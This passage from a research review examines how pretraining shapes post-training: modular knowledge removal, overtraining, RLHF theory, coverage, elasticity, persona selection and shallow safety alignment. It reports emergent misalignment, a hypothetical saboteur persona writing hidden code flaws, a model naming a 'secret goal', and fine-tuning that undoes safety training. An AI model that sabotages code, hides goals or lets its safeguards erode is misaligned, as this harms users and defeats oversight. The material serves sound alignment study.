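However, that model lacked the skill because of its data, not its architecture. Together, the experiments show that architecture changes a base model's skills and that some missing skills are hard to add later. Both findings concern competence, and they do not directly show that Canon layers change what post-training achieves.

### Modules that can be switched off

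Architecture can also serve a safety purpose. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) wanted a single model that could provide advanced virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and lack that knowledge for all other users. They did the work at AE Studio, a technology company, in collaboration with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small feed-forward module to every layer for each sensitive subject. When a batch of training text is about virology, the main network and the virology module predict it together. Each update on that text changes the module but only sometimes changes the main network (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology collects in the module. General text always updates the main network, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes active too, so that the network learns to work with or without it. After training, developers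 can delete the virology module to remove most of what the model learned from virology papers.

The main experiment trained an 800-million-parameter model on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The researchers expressed performance on a subject as the fraction of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the same loss, so 0.5 means performing as well as the ordinary model did halfway through.

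GRAM gave results similar to those of separate models trained on text with the unwanted subjects filtered out, and it used a fifth of the compute. When half of the training text had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering. It held the removed subjects to 0.60, while filtering left them at 0.85 because it let unlabelled documents through. Neither figure is near zero, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict the text of a virology paper.

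The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from the removed subject. Models made with GRAM or filtering recovered little. A model that had learned the subject normally and then gone through an "unlearning" procedure after pretraining recovered most of it, so the timing of the intervention matters here. Removal became more effective relative to an ordinary model as size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though Roland and colleagues note that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

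Other researchers are trying to build a similar structure without changing pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) starts from a finished mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of many feed-forward blocks. The method adds new blocks, moves hazardous knowledge into them and then removes them. It still needs a light round of unlearning for the hazardous knowledge left in the original parameters.

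GRAM shows that developers can build a safeguard into a model's architecture during pretraining. But deleting a module changes what the model knows, which is different from changing its inclinations. Without its virology module, a model might still willingly answer a dangerous question, but answer it badly. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning or RLHF would strengthen or erode the separation, and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

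### Longer training and the learning rate

More pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning, even though it generally improves the base model. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B saved at different points in its pretraining. They used Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Before fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did better than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it did about 2% worse than that copy on ARC, a set of science questions, and up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following. Its overall performance fell to the level of a copy pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

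This is an interaction between the stages, because the two copies swapped ranks on the same benchmarks and rescaling the scores could not explain that reversal. The effect may not occur in every model, since a model with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

The copies came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had been trained on more text but also had a lower learning rate. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training small models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens each and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. The longer a model had trained, the more its predictions worsened when a fixed amount of random noise was added to its parameters or when it was fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate. Choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model prevented the damage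 on some tasks but not others.

They explain the effect with a simplified two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Suppose that later changes to the model act like random noise with variance $\gamma^2$ in every parameter. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ then changes the expected pretraining loss after the noise by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n,$$

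where $d$ is the number of inputs. The feature removes an error of $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to damage, at a cost of $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. If $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5, a feature of strength 2 can lower the loss by up to 3, but a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by at least 0.04. Continuing to pretrain therefore helps at first and eventually hurts.

The learning rate also matters. Lowering it towards the end of pretraining, as is usual, improves the base model. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares this practice with keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. The table shows the difference in points between the constant rate's average score and the best average from any schedule that lowered the rate, with positive values favouring the constant rate.

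| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 350 billion | No | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | 500 billion | No | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | 350 billion | Yes | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion | 500 billion | Yes | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | No | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | Yes | −0.3 | +1.4 |

A gain of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, but the constant rate was behind before SFT and ahead after it in all six settings. This is weaker evidence of an interaction than the OLMo-1B result, because the tests before and after SFT were different. Without midtraining, for example, the base models were tested on common sense and simple knowledge, while the fine-tuned models were tested on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The models trained at a constant rate might already have been better at the skills in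 those later tests before SFT.

The proposed explanation resembles Springer and colleagues' account. Lowering the learning rate left the one-billion-parameter model in a region where the loss curved two to three times as sharply, so a small change to the parameters could do more harm. Models in sharper regions also tended to score worse after SFT (a correlation of −0.71, based on only a few models). If this explanation is right, the falling learning rate may explain some of the decline in OLMo-1B.

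Neither study reports how often its models refused harmful requests or gave harmful answers, even though the Anthropic-HH dataset is partly about harmlessness. The closest measure is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but it is only one part of an average. A longer-trained model's greater sensitivity could mean that the same fine-tuning changes its behaviour more. It could also mean that developers have to fine-tune the model more gently to protect its knowledge, and so change its behaviour less.

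## Theories of how the base model limits later training

The OLMo-1B result shows that the same fine-tuning can turn out differently on two base models. It does not show how far a base model can prevent later training from achieving what developers want. Several theories attribute this limit to different factors: the probability of a particular response, the share of good responses within reach, the relative sizes of the datasets, or the range of characters a model can write.

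### Reward and the reference model

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective, which is reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference model, is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The solution, which is the reference model reweighted by reward, takes only a few lines to derive. Let

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

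where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$, and substituting this into $F$ leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term is the same for every $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

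Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the better one's reward advantage divided by $\beta$ is 5. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gives that response a probability of 10%, its odds rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, a probability of 94%. If its probability starts at 0.1%, it reaches only 13%, and if it starts at zero, it remains zero.

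This limit is fairly weak. An advantage of about 9.7 would also bring the 0.1% response to 94%, because each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires only another 2.3. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the formula doesn't put any response out of reach. It also doesn't eliminate any response. A harmful response that starts at 10% and has a disadvantage of 5 falls to about 0.07%, and someone who samples 1,300 responses still has a better-than-even chance of seeing it.

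In practice, the way training searches for the optimum imposes a tighter limit. The model learns from its own responses, and a run with 31,000 prompts and sixteen attempts at each produces about half a million of them. A response with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly never appear, so no reward can reinforce it directly. Rare responses that do appear become more likely only slowly at first. In the two-response example, the initial update to the better response's score is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 90 times smaller at 0.1% than at 10%.

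Such head starts matter because training stops well short of the optimum. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a mathematical post from 2026, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. A poor start can be overcome, at least in the toy model of the post *Physics of RL*, where reasoning that explicitly aims at reward can still become dominant from a lower starting probability if the training tasks are diverse enough.

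The formula is also weaker evidence about the base model than it seems, because $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model after SFT. In SFT, developers supply good responses, so the model does not have to produce them first, and the next-token loss pushes hardest on tokens to which the model gave low probability. SFT could raise the probability of a response from 0.1% to 10%, and reinforcement learning could then raise it to 94%. This order fits a finding by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which traced most safety-relevant properties of Gemini to pretraining and SFT together, not to reinforcement learning.

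The formula also assumes that training adjusts each response separately and includes the penalty, and both assumptions often fail. A network's responses share parameters, so rewarding one polite refusal makes others more likely, including refusals the model has never written. Some developers also drop the penalty. The optimum is then whatever earns the most reward, and the starting model affects only the search for it.

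### Coverage

If later training depends on finding good responses, a developer would like to know in advance whether the base model can produce them. Average loss is a poor guide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose measuring

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ is a distribution of responses it ought to be able to produce. The measure is the share of those responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so a lower number is better.

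An invented example shows how this differs from loss. Suppose two models are given 100 problems with one right answer each. Model A gives every right answer a probability of 5%. Model B gives the right answer a probability of 100% on 90 problems and one in a trillion on the other ten. A's average loss is ln 20, or about 3.0, while B's is lower, at a tenth of ln 10¹², or about 2.8. B also does far better on a single try. But with 100 attempts at each problem and a program to pick out the right answers, A solves more than 99% of the problems and B still solves only 90%. $\text{Cov}_{100}$, which is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, predicts A's advantage with 100 attempts.

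Best-of-N sampling means picking the best of many attempts. Chen and colleagues prove that it falls short of ideal performance by an amount proportional to $\text{Cov}_N$, up to constants, when the number of attempts is on the order of $N$. They also explain why pretraining tends to produce good coverage even though it doesn't directly optimise for it. Whenever the training text contains a response to which a model assigns a probability $N$ times too low, the model's loss increases by at least log $N$. A model that does this for many responses would fit the text noticeably worse than other models, so minimising the loss tends to rule it out.

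Pretraining data limits the coverage a model inherits. Suppose that 10% of continuations in the pretraining text are correct, and that the model gives too little probability to 1% of all continuations. In the worst case, all of that 1% are correct, and the model misses a tenth of the correct continuations. If only 1% of continuations were correct, the model could miss all of them. A filter that discards much of the useful text on a subject could therefore leave later training with few correct continuations to find, even if the model's overall loss hardly changed.

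More pretraining does not always help either. Chen and colleagues trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that the KL divergence from the data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one for repeated sampling. Springer and colleagues attributed OLMo-1B's decline to its growing sensitivity to parameter changes. Worsening coverage is another reason a better text predictor could be a worse starting point for later training.

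The theory's main guarantee assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the data distribution exactly. This is unrealistic for web text, although Chen and colleagues extend part of the result to cases where no setting does. Nobody can measure coverage directly, because that would require the true probability of every passage in the data. To choose among saved copies of a model, Chen and colleagues instead suggest comparing them in pairs and counting how often each copy makes a held-out passage $N$ times less likely than the other does. They choose the copy with the lowest count in its worst pairing.

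Their proofs also concern Best-of-N, and the link to reinforcement learning is less certain. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this link on three small models that could perform two simple operations on strings of digits but had never seen the two combined. None solved any held-out combination in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of the models remained at zero, as the theory would predict, but the third reached 48%. Its training logs showed that it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training prompts beforehand. These rare successes, which the held-out test had not revealed, were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to work. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, similarly find that several surprising successes of reinforcement learning, such as learning from a single example, depend on a base model that already suits the task.

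Coverage is probably less of an obstacle for alignment than for mathematics, because polite refusals are short and common on the web. More often, the difficulty is that the model can also produce harmful responses, which $\text{Cov}_N$ for good responses does not measure. Best-of-N also needs a reliable way to recognise the best response, and it is much easier to check a sum than to check whether an answer is honest.

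### Elasticity

A base model might also limit how long alignment lasts. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They use "resistance" for a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution. They also describe "rebound", in which a more thoroughly aligned model returns towards that distribution faster when trained in the opposite direction.

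Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. A good predictor can store text compactly because likelier tokens need fewer bits. They represent each dataset as a branching tree of possible responses and assume that a model can capture the tree only to a certain depth, which increases with the model's size. They also assume that response probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare.

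The theorem involves a large dataset $D_1$, which stands for pretraining, a small one $D_2$, which stands for alignment, and an even smaller one $D_3$, which stands for later fine-tuning. Let $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ be normalised measures of how badly the model compresses the first two. As $D_3$ grows, both get worse, and

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|} \ll 1, \quad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|} \gg 1.$$

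The symbol $\Theta$ means "proportional to, within constant factors". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, a little extra fine-tuning damages the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as much as it changes the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

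The theorem has a serious weakness when applied to real training. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, where only their sizes matter. Developers train on them in sequence, and recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. In a single mixture, the demonstrations for InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts would have been a negligible share of the data, yet fine-tuning on them changed the model's behaviour substantially. A theory based only on dataset size therefore has trouble explaining why alignment works at all. The sign of the normalised measure is also a problem. The printed definition subtracts the compression rate from a constant, so smaller values should mean worse compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret them as better, and their conclusion depends on that interpretation.

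The experiments are more direct, though their results could have other explanations. To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved a copy of each one a third of the way through, two thirds of the way through and at the end. They then trained later copies on responses from earlier ones, and earlier copies on responses from later ones. Training later copies on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons. For example, with Llama2-7B on a general instruction dataset, the loss was 0.159 when the second copy was trained on the first copy's responses and 0.202 when the first was trained on the second's. On safety data, the gap was under 6% in seven of nine comparisons.

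A lower loss here could have causes other than the model being pulled back. The two directions use different target texts, and responses from the earlier copy may be easier to predict. The later copy has also already trained on the data that produced the earlier one. Every copy had been through some fine-tuning, so these comparisons don't measure a return to the base model itself.

To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of either safe answers or positive film reviews, then trained them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models first trained on more safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse than models trained on fewer. The decline levelled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models nearing their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models,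 and in TinyLlama models pretrained on 3 trillion tokens rather than 2 trillion.

Elasticity predicts the last result, but so does Springer and colleagues' work. If longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change, unsafe examples should affect it faster, whether or not anything draws it towards its pretraining data. Distinguishing the two explanations requires measuring where the model ends up.

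Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took such a measurement in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two aligned models, Qwen and Llama, on harmless instruction data, using either the examples that produced the largest gradients or those that produced moderate ones. The table gives the KL divergence of each resulting model from its pretrained and aligned versions, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded. Before this fine-tuning, that share was 2.1% for Qwen and 3.2% for Llama.

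| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from aligned | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Middling gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions and less safe, which supports the idea of a return. The evidence on what causes the return is weaker. Bach and colleagues checked whether these gradients point from the aligned parameters back towards the pretrained ones, and found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, in certain parts of the final layer and none in the middle layers. Many of the large-gradient examples also called for very short answers where the aligned model would have written long ones, so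 part of the shift may come from unlearning a chatty style.

If Ji and colleagues are right about the effect of dataset size, training on a few thousand alignment examples at the end will always be easy to undo, and alignment would last longer if developers used much more alignment data or introduced it earlier. Ji and colleagues did not test this, and they list the lack of experiments covering all of pretraining and alignment as a limitation.

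### Selecting a character

The theories so far concern responses and datasets, and none of them explains why training on one subject should change a model's behaviour on another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation based on the characters a model learns. To predict text by many kinds of people, a model has to learn how different people speak and act, including fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training then narrows down which of these characters, or personas, the assistant is.

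Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe this as updating a probability distribution on evidence. In their account, a base model implicitly holds many hypotheses about the assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted the assistant's response and weakens the others. In the notation of Bayes' rule, for a character $c$ and examples $(x_i, y_i)$,

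$$P(c \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(c)\prod_i P(y_i \mid x_i, c).$$

The starting distribution determines the model's alignment prior, the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model predicts for a character such as an AI assistant.

Consider a model that developers fine-tune on code with hidden security flaws, in reply to users who asked only for working code. With invented figures for three possible characters, Bayes' rule gives:

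| Character | Before training | Chance of writing flawed code | After one example | After five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 90% | 1% | 28% | Under 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 9% | 20% | 56% | 8% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 16% | 92% |

The training data contains only flawed code, but a saboteur would also behave badly elsewhere. This would explain emergent misalignment, the finding that models fine-tuned on insecure code can later express a wish to harm people. Now suppose the user asks for flawed code, perhaps for a security class, and all three characters would supply it 90% of the time. The code then favours none of them, so their probabilities stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Similarly, when researchers added such requests to a real model's training prompts, the same code no longer made the model broadly misaligned.

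Bayes' rule and the solution for RLHF both multiply a starting probability by a factor that depends on training. A character that starts with zero probability therefore stays at zero, and an unlikely one needs more evidence. But Bayes' rule is applied here to whole characters, so a few examples can change behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover.

On this view, it also matters less which stage the evidence comes from. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. If descriptions of an assistant work as evidence about its character, pretraining text about AI could contribute to alignment or undo it. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about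 hiding its "secret goal", the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard example from writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in post-training encouraged that goal.

They allow that post-training can do more than select. It can teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool, and the resulting assistant need not be a single consistent character. They also consider a stricter version, in which fine-tuning only updates the model's predictions on new evidence, and judge it somewhat too strong, partly because of an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model continue a user's message that promised one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails. When heads meant a dice problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Its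 base model gave the two outcomes about equal odds across many versions of the test. Because the model was writing the user's words, a change confined to the assistant's character should not have affected the coin.

Other results also suggest that fine-tuning does more than select a character. *Persona corruption and role miscasting*, a study of models with emergent misalignment, compared the internal representations of different roles before and after narrow fine-tuning. The assistant's role appeared to shift more than the others, which suggests that training altered that character instead of just choosing another from a fixed set. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes fine-tuning as amplifying a character already present in the model, but its early results suggest that a constrained training method caused the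 effect. Bayes' rule does not account for the training method, because the same examples provide the same evidence however a developer trains on them.

The theory is also hard to refute. Assistants sometimes contradict themselves about simple sums, or comply with a harmful request after a string of apparent gibberish, and few human characters would do either. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a model trying to portray its character but doing so badly. They may be right, but this explanation could cover almost any behaviour that does not fit the theory. Using the theory to predict how a model will generalise before anyone has trained it would be a more useful test.

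How well persona theory holds up may depend on the amount of post-training. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour in a network that starts from random parameters and so has no characters to select, as it has in chess and Go. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training runs to give models more opportunity to learn behaviour that does not come from any character in the pretraining text. They did not notice the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the theory is already an incomplete model of how AI behaves and that relying on it for the safety of superintelligent systems is risky.

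## Tests of whether later training adds abilities or brings out existing ones

If post-training mostly selects a character that the base model can already write, it may also mostly select among abilities the model already has. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave this idea its best-known form, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here meaning all of post-training) only teaches it which of its existing formats to use in conversation with people.

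If post-training only brings out what is already in the base model, as the hypothesis holds, then its effect depends on which base model it starts from. The hypothesis therefore implies that the two stages interact, though it might seem to support a clean division between them.

### Aligning with a thousand examples, or none

Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if the hypothesis is right, fine-tuning on a small number of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned LLaMa 65B on 1,000 examples, totaling about 750,000 tokens. Of the examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 came from an existing instruction dataset. The researchers wrote the other 200 in the even tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases,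 and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples.

This is good evidence that a strong base model needs little fine-tuning to hold a conversation, but weaker evidence about where abilities come from. GPT-4 has a different base model, so comparing LIMA with it does not isolate the effect of post-training, and the workers judged which response was better rather than checking answers against a key. The evidence on safety was also limited. Only 13 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including only six of the ten with malicious intent.

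Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, prompted base models instead of fine-tuning them. The prompt contained general instructions and three example exchanges in which the assistant acknowledged the question, went through detailed points and finished with a summary. On 1,000 test instructions, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with this prompt matched or beat the post-trained versions.

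Lin and colleagues compared base and aligned models token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat write responses, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were often words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the differences were largest near the start of the response. The two models mostly agreed on factual words.

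The method favors the base model by giving it the aligned model's earlier words at every position. Once the response begins "I cannot", the base model only has to continue a refusal. A small share of tokens can also have a large effect. At 7.8%, a 300-token response contains about 23 tokens that the base model would not have ranked in its top three, and one of them may be the "cannot" that makes the response a refusal.

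### Shallow safety training

Safety training also mainly changes the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful material and found that the two versions' predictions differed far more over the first few tokens than later. They then made the base models begin each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, this reduced the rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models could already continue a refusal, so a model can do well on such a test even if safety training has taught it little more than the opening.

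The training loss produces the largest updates for unlikely tokens, so the later tokens of a refusal receive only small updates if its opening already makes them likely. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops a similar argument mathematically for SFT and DPO. Each update leaves the later predictions close to the base model's, so the next update to them is also small.

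Safety training that mainly changes the start of a response is fragile, because a response that starts differently soon reaches positions that the training barely changed. But post-training doesn't have to be this shallow. When Qi and colleagues added examples in which a response starts badly and then switches to a refusal, the changes extended further into the response and the model often became more robust.

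### Gains that a change of style does not explain

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models for tasks that are less forgiving than conversation and can be scored more objectively, such as mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Performance improved roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The formula must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but scores had not levelled off after 100 examples.

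To find out what was improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama-3 models. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples rose into the thousands. The researchers allow, though, that the models may have been learning to apply reasoning they already had.

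Their most damaging result for LIMA is that its measure of success, preference between responses, is a poor guide to ability, at least in mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The first copy got 14.7% of the test problems right and the second 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the first copy's response 84.4% of the time and the second's 0.24%.

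Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the stylistic part of alignment from the rest. A transformer's last step multiplies its final internal representation $h$ by a matrix $W$ to score every token in the vocabulary. They left the rest of the base model unchanged and trained only a correction to that matrix, so that

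$$\text{scores} = (W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W)\,h_{\text{base}}$$

imitated the aligned model's predictions. The correction can favour some words over others, but it cannot change how earlier layers combine information from the text. The table gives their results for Llama 2.

| Model | Maths problems solved | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
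| 7B base with correction | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B aligned | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base with correction | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B aligned | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

On average, the correction recovered all of the safety gain, about four fifths of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in mathematics. A problem about the cost of a bakery order shows that style can help with the steps of a calculation without making the final answer correct. The base model ignored the quantities and added three prices together. With the correction, it multiplied each price by its quantity and correctly got \$204, \$160 and \$330, but added them up to \$894. The aligned model gave the correct total, \$694.

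Fine-tuning the 7B base model on LIMA's examples, by contrast, raised its rate of harmful responses from 66% to 84%. The model became more responsive but not more cautious, so a model can have a helpful manner without a habit of refusing, even though both count as "style". The corrected and aligned models both scored zero, the lowest possible score, so the test could not detect any deeper difference between them.

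### Measuring adaptation in bits

Whether a change counts as superficial in these studies depends on the researchers' chosen test: few examples, no fine-tuning, or a new output layer. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put them on one scale. For a task $T$ and a target score $\delta$, they define the task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target:

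$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

$C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the same minimum when the program can also use a model with weights $\theta$. The difference between them,

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta),$$

is the information the model contains about doing the task that well. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many complex tasks, a short program is enough once it has access to a pretrained model.

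The program could contain a prompt, a compressed set of fine-tuning examples, or a small set of additional weights. Its length includes this material and the code that uses it, but not standard software libraries. In most experiments, Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from models at the end of their first training stage, before midtraining could add instruction data.

Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Longer programs hardly improved on that. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

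This helps reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues' results. The first large gain can require little adaptation while further gains require much more, so the results conflict only if they are held to a single target score. This flexibility also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues do not set a length above which adaptation stops being superficial.

They also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, and the pretrained 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of all its weights. After post-training, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to either model. On this measure, much of the effect of post-training is to make an ability easy to reach. But it also raised SmolLM3's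 best maths score from 58.4% to 82.8%, higher than any program they tried could get from the pretrained version. Part of that gain may come from practice, since the post-training data included the benchmark's training problems.

All these lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can find the shortest program in general. No one can yet estimate $C(T_\delta)$ without a model, so the amount of information in the model remains unknown. Length also doesn't measure the effort of finding the program. A long search through many examples could produce a short prompt, and only the prompt's length would count.

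### Reinforcement learning and repeated sampling

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that pretraining sets the ceiling for every kind of post-training, including reinforcement learning. Its evidence is that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples brought a model up to the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview. Such a ceiling would be surprising, since reinforcement learning has produced strategies in Go that no human taught the system.

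Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities to language models when the reward depends on a checkable answer. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

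Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and reinforcement learning raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average pass@128 is 96%. The trained model's average pass@128 is only 50% because it never solves B, even though it solves A far more reliably than the base model does.

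Yue and colleagues found that trained Qwen and Llama models solved more problems than their base models in a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. This held on every maths benchmark they tried. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

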